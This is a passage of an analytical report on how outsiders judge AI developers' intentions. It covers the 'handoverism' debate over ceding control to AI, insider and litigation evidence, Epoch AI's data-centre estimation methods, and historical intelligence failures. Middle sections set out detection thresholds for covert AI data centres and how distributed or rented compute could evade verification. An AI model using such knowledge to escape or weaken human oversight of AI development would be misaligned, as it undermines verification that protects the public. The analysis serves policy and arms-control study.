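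More people spoke out in the following weeks. In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described a continuing "preference cascade", in which people voice opinions they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. His examples included the resignation of David Robinson and a day of testimony in New York City. Amodei's essay had also linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter whose title is also the goal of his plan. Outsiders can count a letter's signatories, but during a cascade that number depends on how safe people feel as well as on what they believe, so a sudden rise needn't mean that anyone has changed their mind.

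### The dispute over "handoverism"

By November the argument had shifted to what the companies' staff would do with a working superintelligence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. The definition covers both a prediction and a preference, and a person can hold either without the other. For example, someone who expects humans to lose control may dread it.

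Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made an early version of the charge in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. In the published text, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he writes that many people in the industry expect humans to lose their primacy but seldom admit it. He stresses that these are his own views, not the company's. His example is a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, competition pushes them to hand control to the AI systems, and the same happens across the economy. AI could therefore end up in control even if nobody intended it.

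*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who makes a similar prediction. He told Teslo that a world ruled by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that he feared extinction more. Teslo also estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, and that this view is more common inside the companies. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before the essay appeared. The employee she quotes would also be hard to classify as a supporter or an opponent, since he expected a handover without wanting one.

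Mills then linked the idea to Anthropic in her report of 25 November. She cited unnamed sources and a slide, several years old and disclosed in litigation, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also listed remarks by Amodei. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. In an essay that year he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. The first remark is a forecast, and he offered the second as one possibility among several. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

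In his denial the same day, Amodei distinguished government from particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks it is often desirable for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself. He also argued that he has defended many unpopular views in public and would have defended this one if he held it.

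Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's earlier writing and found them consistent. The closest he found to a contradiction was a slide from a 2023 presentation, which he doubts the company had fully approved. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Amodei's consistency over the years could reflect either sincerity or caution.

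The denial is weak evidence of the executive's views. Williams points out that the public strongly dislikes the idea of a handover, so an executive who favoured one would deny it too, particularly a week after his company went public and while its shares were below their opening price.

The accusers also have interests. Mowshowitz thinks the view attributed to "top AI executives" in Mills's first report comes largely from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers and staff. Amodei accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one senior competitor, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, agreed with that criticism.

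Opinions on handover do not divide by company either. Jan Leike of Anthropic rejects the silent consensus, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to keep control but warns that the industry is not on course to ensure this. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", wrote that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but organisations end up giving more and more of themselves over to the technology whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz himself thinks every company building superintelligence is in effect planning a handover, because none has a stable plan for avoiding one.

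A court order for every message Anthropic's staff have sent would not settle the dispute, because nobody at the company has yet had to decide whether to overrule a system plainly wiser than they are. In the meantime, outsiders can track narrower commitments. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei says the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. If Anthropic dropped either position while it was ahead, that would be better evidence of its intentions than another denial.

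### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of their colleagues. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them think the company is reckless. If five of those 100 resign and say why, while the contented 900 keep working, the public hears five accounts that all agree. All five may be truthful, but their accounts are weak evidence of how common their opinion is.

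Contracts can have the opposite effect, by suppressing criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused anyway. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Until then, outsiders could not have known whether so few former employees criticised OpenAI because they were satisfied or because they were bound by contract. Legal protection for whistleblowers can help with such contracts, but it helps less with employees who keep quiet because most of their savings are in the company's shares.

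Litigants also choose which documents to publicise. In March 2024, OpenAI published Sutskever's email about openness because Musk's reply, "Yup", helped its defence. Musk's side chose the passages from Brockman's diary. Neither side had a reason to publicise documents that embarrassed both or helped neither.

An employee's opinion is also not the company's intention. Coxon could not have decided to pause Anthropic's training, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk does not commit the company to anything. Employees can still limit what their leaders do. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. If a similar share of a company's researchers refused to work on a particular model, its executives' intentions would matter much less.

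### The lack of comparable evidence from China

No lawsuit has made the internal emails of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's, and no Chinese researcher's resignation has drawn anything like the publicity of Coxon's. The inside accounts that exist tend to be about matters other than what the companies want AI for. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged that the team had passed off other companies' models as its own, which Huawei denied.

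Chinese researchers sometimes express worries in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. The Chinese government organises the conference, so his remarks are closer to an executive's interview than to a leaked email. They suggest that officials tolerate such talk, but they do not show what DeepSeek's staff say to each other.

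Outsiders can learn very little from the silence of other Chinese employees. Suppose 200 researchers in the United States and 200 in China think their employer is reckless, and one in 50 says so publicly in the United States but only one in 2,000 does in China. Outsiders would hear from about four American researchers and most likely no Chinese ones, even though the two groups were equally worried. These numbers are invented, but a Chinese critic probably does have more to fear from both the company and the state.

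Because of this imbalance, it is safer to compare plans with plans and interviews with interviews, and to use the emails only for judging OpenAI. A reader who compares Brockman's diary with the Five-Year Plan will find American developers quarrelsome and ambitious and Chinese ones orderly, because the diary records a private worry and the plan went through many official drafts. Other readers make the opposite mistake and assume that whatever Chinese companies keep hidden must be worse than what came out in the Oakland courtroom.

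Governments face the same imbalance. Officials in Beijing can freely read the trial exhibits and Coxon's post, while officials in Washington need spies to get similar material about Chinese companies. The American material may not reassure Beijing, though, since Chinese state media treated even Amodei's warnings as a manoeuvre. The imbalance also distorts comparisons between American companies. The public knows far more about the private ambitions of OpenAI's founders than about those of Google's AI leaders, largely because one of OpenAI's founders sued the others.

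## Physical evidence of AI programmes, and past weapons programmes that were misjudged

Outsiders know little about what Chinese AI researchers tell each other, but they can count the cooling units at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Physical evidence like this is expensive to fake, and it can become public without anyone resigning or suing. But it mostly shows what a company or government can do, so outsiders still have to infer what it plans to do.

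### What outsiders can observe without permission

In arms control, "national technical means" are ways of checking on a country that need little or no access to it, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies the term to AI. Satellite photography is probably the most useful of them, because the largest data centres are enormous. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.)

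Electricity use is also hard to conceal. A one-gigawatt site uses as much power as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the local utility has to know about it.

Sales records show where many of the chips went. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

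In June, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company were together on course to spend more cash on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies can't recover this money once it is spent, so spending on this scale shows that they expect strong demand for AI. But it doesn't show whether they plan to build superintelligence or to rent out computers, because they would expect strong demand in either case.

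Job advertisements and publications can also be evidence of a programme. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET report, notes that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was still advertising for staff in early 2021, a few months after its founding. A sudden stop in publishing can be just as informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but the same inference is riskier with AI companies, which may stop publishing only to keep their methods from competitors.

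### How Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find a data centre and estimate what is inside. They start with news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, modern AI data centres have cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

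The researchers then count the cooling equipment, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans that are 5.5 metres across. Using a model it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch estimates that this equipment provides 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document.

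Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides the cooling capacity by a correction factor to get the power available to the computers, which it calls IT power. To estimate how many chips the site could run, it divides IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the supporting equipment need. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a site uses, so it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months earlier. It expresses the total as "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

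The computing power that a data centre can get from a given amount of electricity depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents for the site in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Huawei's chips were as efficient as Google's would overestimate the Chinese site's computing power by over 60,000 H100-equivalents.

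Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Horinger, this gives a range of about 120 to 240 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

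Some mistakes are much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Several sources together give a better estimate than any one of them. For Abilene, Epoch's six sources gave estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

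Epoch also publishes a capital cost for each site, $6.4 billion for Horinger. It calculates this by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of the chips or location, so the figure adds no evidence of how much Huawei is investing. The estimates of Horinger's power, computing capacity and cost all rest largely on the same cooling units, so a politician who cited them as three separate signs of Chinese ambition would be overstating the evidence.

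On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are easier to find. Some of the missing capacity is not deliberately hidden, since many data centres under 100 MW are too obscure to attract news reports.

### What a data centre is for

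Even if Epoch AI's figures for the Omaha data centre are exactly right, they don't show whether Google is training its next model there, running its current one for customers, or doing both. Epoch defines AI data centres as places that companies may use to "experiment on, train, and deploy" models, and one site can do all three in the same week. Epoch lists Omaha's user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks this as speculative.

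Two computing centres in Wuhan, a city in central China, show how little can be learned from the outside of a building. Hannas and colleagues describe the centres, which stand side by side. One hosts Zidong Taichu, a model whose developers hope it will lead to AGI, and reportedly also served 300 companies by September 2024. The other does work for genome sequencing, aerospace and national defence. Satellite images would show the two buildings but not these uses, which outsiders know about mainly because Chinese institutions advertise them.

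The AI centre in Wuhan is also small. Its capacity is 400 petaflops, equivalent to a few hundred H100 chips and less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Hannas and colleagues describe an approach in which AI learns by interacting with a real or simulated city. If that approach did lead to AGI, outsiders would have had little warning from the size of China's data centres.

A lack of computing capacity is also ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. This could mean that China isn't racing to superintelligence, or that it wants to but can't buy enough chips because American export controls have made them scarce. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed the plan, and a larger campus could just as easily serve banks and factories.

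A finished model is harder to observe than the data centre where it was trained. It is a file, so a company can use it internally without causing any change that a satellite could detect. OpenAI's researchers may be using the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra every day without outsiders knowing. Such models are especially important for judging a rival's intentions, because the rival might use them to develop successors or weapons before selling them.

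### Whether a covert project would be noticed

DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025 led some analysts to doubt that they could follow Chinese AI at all. In May of that year, Hannas and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor its allies had a dependable system for following China's progress. CSET has an interest in this claim, since it has developed a prototype of such a system (described in its *China's Advanced AI Research*), but DeepSeek did surprise Washington.

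Better surveillance might not have prevented the surprise at DeepSeek's rise. The company had been publishing models and technical papers throughout 2024, but many observers missed them. A more accurate count of its chips might even have misled them, because people were impressed by how much DeepSeek had achieved with limited computing power. Hannas and colleagues also take its rise as confirmation that China and the United States are racing to build AGI. They have other evidence of China's goals, but analysts' difficulty in tracking the country is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek's rise confirms such a race.

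A state that was hiding an AI project would be even harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Little else, because the building is too small to need so much cooling |
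| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor units | Almost any commercial building; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from one analysis, researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. But none of these estimates assumes that the owner is trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger would fall within that range.

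Estimates of how long detection would take are scarce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that locating large data centres could take "days or weeks". It describes sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and says intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. This estimate is for a determined search for large buildings. It does not cover how long it would take to discover that a known commercial site had begun secret military work, and it includes no measured success rate.

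*Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies the AI 2040 scenario, mentions an attempt to model covert projects directly. Many members of the team had different intuitions, and they remain substantially uncertain. Their disagreement is understandable, because such a model depends on guesses about spies, defectors and luck as well as on physical evidence such as the size of cooling towers.

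A state could also spread its computing across several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to act as one, so several sites of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret sites, although tracking would require cooperation from the countries involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that infrared images could help find hidden sites, but that well-guarded or underwater data centres would probably escape such methods.

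Even a covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it would probably train models more slowly than the leading companies do. But a state that had stolen a finished model would have less need to train one. The computing power needed for a given level of capability also falls as methods improve, so a site that is too small to matter today might be large enough in a few years.

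No covert AI project has come to light that could test these estimates. Weapons programmes have a longer record, and archives, defectors and inspectors have since shown what several of them were doing. The four cases below are famous partly because observers got them wrong, so they are better evidence of how such errors happen than of how often they happen. By contrast, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the verification systems of the later American-Soviet missile treaties had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

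### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. By the following summer Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, which Albert Einstein mentioned in a letter to President Roosevelt. After occupying Norway in 1940, the Germans raised output at a plant there that made heavy water, which is useful in some nuclear reactors. Many of the scientists who had fled to Britain and the United States concluded that Hitler was building a bomb and might get it first.

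Nazi Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they continued with a small research programme. Its last experimental reactor, in the village of Haigerloch, never sustained a chain reaction.

The Allies interpreted most of the physical evidence correctly. Germany did have uranium, heavy water and some of the world's best physicists, but a modest reactor project also needed all three. It was still reasonable in 1939 to fear a German bomb, because ignoring a real one could have lost the Allies the war.

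The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because its original purpose had gone, and almost none of his colleagues followed him. By the following August, when the United States used the bombs against Japan, the project had acquired other purposes.

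The same could happen with AI. If no authoritarian state turned out to be close to building powerful AI, Amodei would lose his first argument against a pause, but AI companies would still have their investors, data centres and plans.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the country, so the photographs could not rule out missiles elsewhere.

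American intelligence estimates in 1957 and 1958 held that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by the early 1960s if Moscow gave their production priority. In public debate, politicians and commentators tended to drop that condition and treat the figure as a forecast. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

The missile gap was in America's favour. The first Soviet missile was cumbersome to launch, and Khrushchev deployed only a handful while he waited for better ones. In August 1960 an American satellite returned photographs that covered more Soviet territory than all previous U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

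Khrushchev convinced the United States that he was strong, but the bluff left him worse off. The United States kept building missiles and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it also let Moscow know that it knew he had been bluffing. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year, because he now had a real weakness to make up for.

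Forecasts of data centres can lead to the same error. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. This is a reasonable estimate of what Huawei could have running by then, but Huawei may run short of chips or money, or change its mind.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling germs as weapons. It lets them keep dangerous microbes for vaccines, treatment and other peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore depend on what its owners intend to do with the microbes, and the convention has no inspectors to check.

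Within two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many Western officials and scientists had seen little reason for Moscow to cheat, because they wrongly assumed it shared the American view that biological weapons had little military value. The United States had given up its own in 1969 partly for that reason.

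The physical signs included satellite photographs of suspicious buildings and an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible because people can catch anthrax by eating infected livestock.

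Outsiders learned the truth mainly from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and scientists who later mapped the victims found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to them.

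The Soviets had misjudged the Americans in turn. They were breaking their own promise not to make biological weapons, and a state that does this can easily assume that others do too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had taken for granted that the United States was still making such weapons in secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them disused or converted to peaceful work.

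### Iraq before 2003

Inspectors had good reason to distrust Saddam Hussein. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq was among the worst failures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large nuclear weapons programme they had known nothing about. Iraq then hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995, and they left the country in 1998.

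In 2002 the American government saw that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes, which could have been parts for uranium centrifuges, and that trucks were moving around suspected chemical sites. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. That October, American intelligence agencies concluded in an official assessment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme.

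Iraq had neither the stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. It had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War, mostly in secret and without good records. The tubes were for rockets, and the defector had made up his story. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume some of the programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had not wanted to look defenceless to Iran. By then the United States and its allies had begun a war that killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

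A presidential commission later found an error in the analysis of the trucks. American satellites had started to photograph the suspected sites more often, so analysts saw more activity and thought that Iraq had increased production. Anyone who tracks AI data centres could make the same mistake. Epoch has been expanding its coverage outside the United States, so a growing number of Chinese sites in its database would partly reflect that expansion.

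The commission also criticised analysts for treating a lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Similar reasoning has appeared in discussions of Chinese AI. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, as saying that "their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a military complex near the capital might conceal a data centre for AGI. He acknowledges having no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that the Communist Party would try to hide them.

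Kuiken and Webster might be right, but an unsuccessful search should still count as some evidence that there is no secret site. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the complex contains a secret data centre, and a 50% chance that a thorough search would miss it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the data centre exists falls to about 11%. It would stay at 20% only if the search had no chance of finding the site. These numbers are invented, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a large site would often leave some trace.

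### What leaders and intelligence agencies look for

Even good physical evidence may not change what a president believes. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo concluded that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different signals. She drew on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

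Intelligence agencies inferred an adversary's intentions from counts of its weapons and forces, which they had the staff and equipment to collect. Leaders relied more on vivid events and on their own impressions of the people they met. If governments reasoned as signalling models assume, both groups would have concentrated on the actions that required the greatest sacrifice from the adversary.

Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, while British intelligence was counting German aircraft and divisions. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their summits, while American agencies were still concentrating on a Soviet arsenal that had changed much less than Soviet policy. Chamberlain was disastrously wrong and Reagan was largely right, so these cases do not show that leaders should always defer to analysts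 who count weapons and troops. Jimmy Carter's advisers read the same reports but disagreed about Soviet intentions for years, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 hardened Carter's own view.

American analysts probably count chips at Horinger and similar sites, while President Trump can draw on his three recent meetings with Xi. The analysts and Trump could easily disagree about whether China is a dangerous rival. More photographs of data centres wouldn't settle the disagreement, because neither the chips nor the conversations show what Beijing would do with a decisive lead.

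### Where AI resembles the earlier cases and where it differs

In each of the four cases, observers had accurate information about a physical object but assumed its purpose. This problem is acute for AI. An intercontinental missile has few uses besides war, so the missile gap was mostly a dispute about numbers. A data centre is more like a Soviet vaccine institute, whose equipment could make either medicines or weapons. But the institutes' military work was illegal under the convention, so finding it revealed that Moscow had lied. No treaty bans the development of superintelligence, so a government that trained one in secret might not be breaking any promise.

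Frontier AI is easier to detect than a biological weapon, as long as it needs data centres as large as the one in Abilene, Texas. It is also mostly developed by companies that announce their data centres because they want customers and investors. A wartime government would have hidden such sites, and in 1942 nobody could have learned about the Manhattan Project from published capital spending. However, a military AI project could hide by renting space in a commercial data centre that thousands of businesses already use, whereas a covert uranium plant would have stood out in 1943 because nobody else had one.

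Counting hardware is also less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Once American satellites had found the Soviet launchers, analysts knew roughly how many missiles Moscow could fire. A trained model can be copied to other data centres, and an update can make it more capable without visibly changing the buildings. An outsider who had located every AI chip in China could estimate the country's computing power well, but would still have to guess how capable its best model was.

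The biggest difference between AI and these weapons programmes may be how quickly AI programmes can expand. The Allies feared a German bomb for more than five years before they found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building one. The American belief in a missile gap lasted about four years. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and outsiders took more than a decade to confirm that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. AI companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years. A government that misjudged a rival's AI programme for as long as the United States misjudged Soviet missiles would probably act on the mistake well before discovering it.

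## Surveys and experiments on what people believe about these intentions

Ordinary citizens see much less of AI companies than investors or spies do, but they have opinions about what the companies and governments want. Those opinions matter because voters can reward or punish a president who slows AI down. These opinions are also hard to measure. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI might think that the companies are greedy, which is a belief about intentions, but she might instead think that chatbots make too many mistakes or that the technology is frightening.

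### Whether people trust AI companies

In late 2025, polling in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that 51% of people did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest. This is one of the clearer survey questions about motives, although it also covers companies that build no frontier models.

Some American results look even worse for the companies. TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports that only 15% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in November and December 2025 trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. When Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 American adults on 18 August who should oversee AI safety, 18% chose an industry coalition. But people can think a company means well and still not want it to supervise itself.

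The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies could develop AI responsibly. Some of them may have doubted that the companies cared about safety, and others that anyone knows how to make AI safe. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more sceptical of how businesses use AI. When Gallup asked "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?", 31% did not trust them at all, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. The question covered all businesses, including banks that let software reject loan applications, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about OpenAI or Google.

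The answer changes again when the question is about AI itself. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 46% of 5,154 American adults surveyed online in July 2026 had confidence in AI "to act in the public interest". That is three times the share who trusted AI companies in Anthropic's survey, but the Rutgers respondents may have been thinking of the software, its users or the companies.

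The overall figure in the Rutgers survey had barely moved since late 2024, but confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A likely explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president and many people judge AI partly by which party is in charge. It is hard to think of anything the companies did that would have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats by about the same amount.

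Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for telling these attitudes apart because its pollsters asked about several of them separately. They telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March. Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, which is a judgement of competence. Eighty percent were somewhat or very concerned about AI, which is closer to fear. The question closest to motives was whether businesses were open enough about their use of AI, and 76% said no.

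The Quinnipiac pollsters also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both the tool and a human. Some of them may have thought two readings are better than one, but doubt about AI's accuracy probably isn't the only reason people are reluctant to rely on it.

Other polls measure distrust or fear of AI without mentioning its makers, and someone could distrust the technology or expect it to do harm while still thinking every AI executive was sincere. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one.

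Americans are also unusually suspicious. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust concentrated almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trusted leading AI brands exceeded the share who distrusted them by about 50 points on average. The companies' plans presumably don't vary by country, so these differences probably reflect something other than knowledge of those plans.

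### What people think governments want

There is less evidence about how people see governments' motives. TechRound reports that in an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 84% of people feared the British government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. In the Pew survey on responsible development, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, but this is not necessarily a belief about intentions. They may have suspected officials of siding with the companies, or they may have thought officials too slow or too ignorant to do the job.

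Survey questions about China tend to be about its capability rather than its intentions. In *What Americans think about the global AI race*, Pew Research Center (2026) reports a survey of American adults conducted between 22 and 28 June. It found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. These answers don't show whether the respondents who chose China expected it to use AI for conquest, for medicine or for selling software.

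These answers also suggest that public opinion is a poor guide to intentions. Amodei and Trump disagree about the size of the American lead, but both think there is one. If they are right, three times as many Americans chose the wrong country as the right one, even though anyone can investigate the question by comparing published models. It is much harder to find out what Xi would do with a lead, so popular beliefs about that deserve even less weight.

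RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China. They may fear what China would do if it led, or just want the jobs and prestige. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. Many Americans were apparently willing to use a Chinese model whatever they thought of China's government.

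None of these results shows what people in China think their own government or the US government wants from AI. Morning Consult's average for Asia is no substitute, because it measures trust in brands. Even a direct poll in China would need careful interpretation, because respondents who suspected their government of reckless ambitions might not tell a pollster. A reassuring result could therefore reflect caution as well as trust.

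### Support for slowing down when China might not

American politicians often argue that strict AI rules would let China win. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it could mean giving up America's lead. The campaign group Public Citizen cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules for AI, even if that slowed its development. Support was 79% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats.

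These polls show broad support for caution, but not necessarily for coordinated restraint. A voter can want companies to test their models before release and still expect the United States to win the race. The Gallup question, as Public Citizen reports it, doesn't mention a rival, which makes slower development sound like a small sacrifice.

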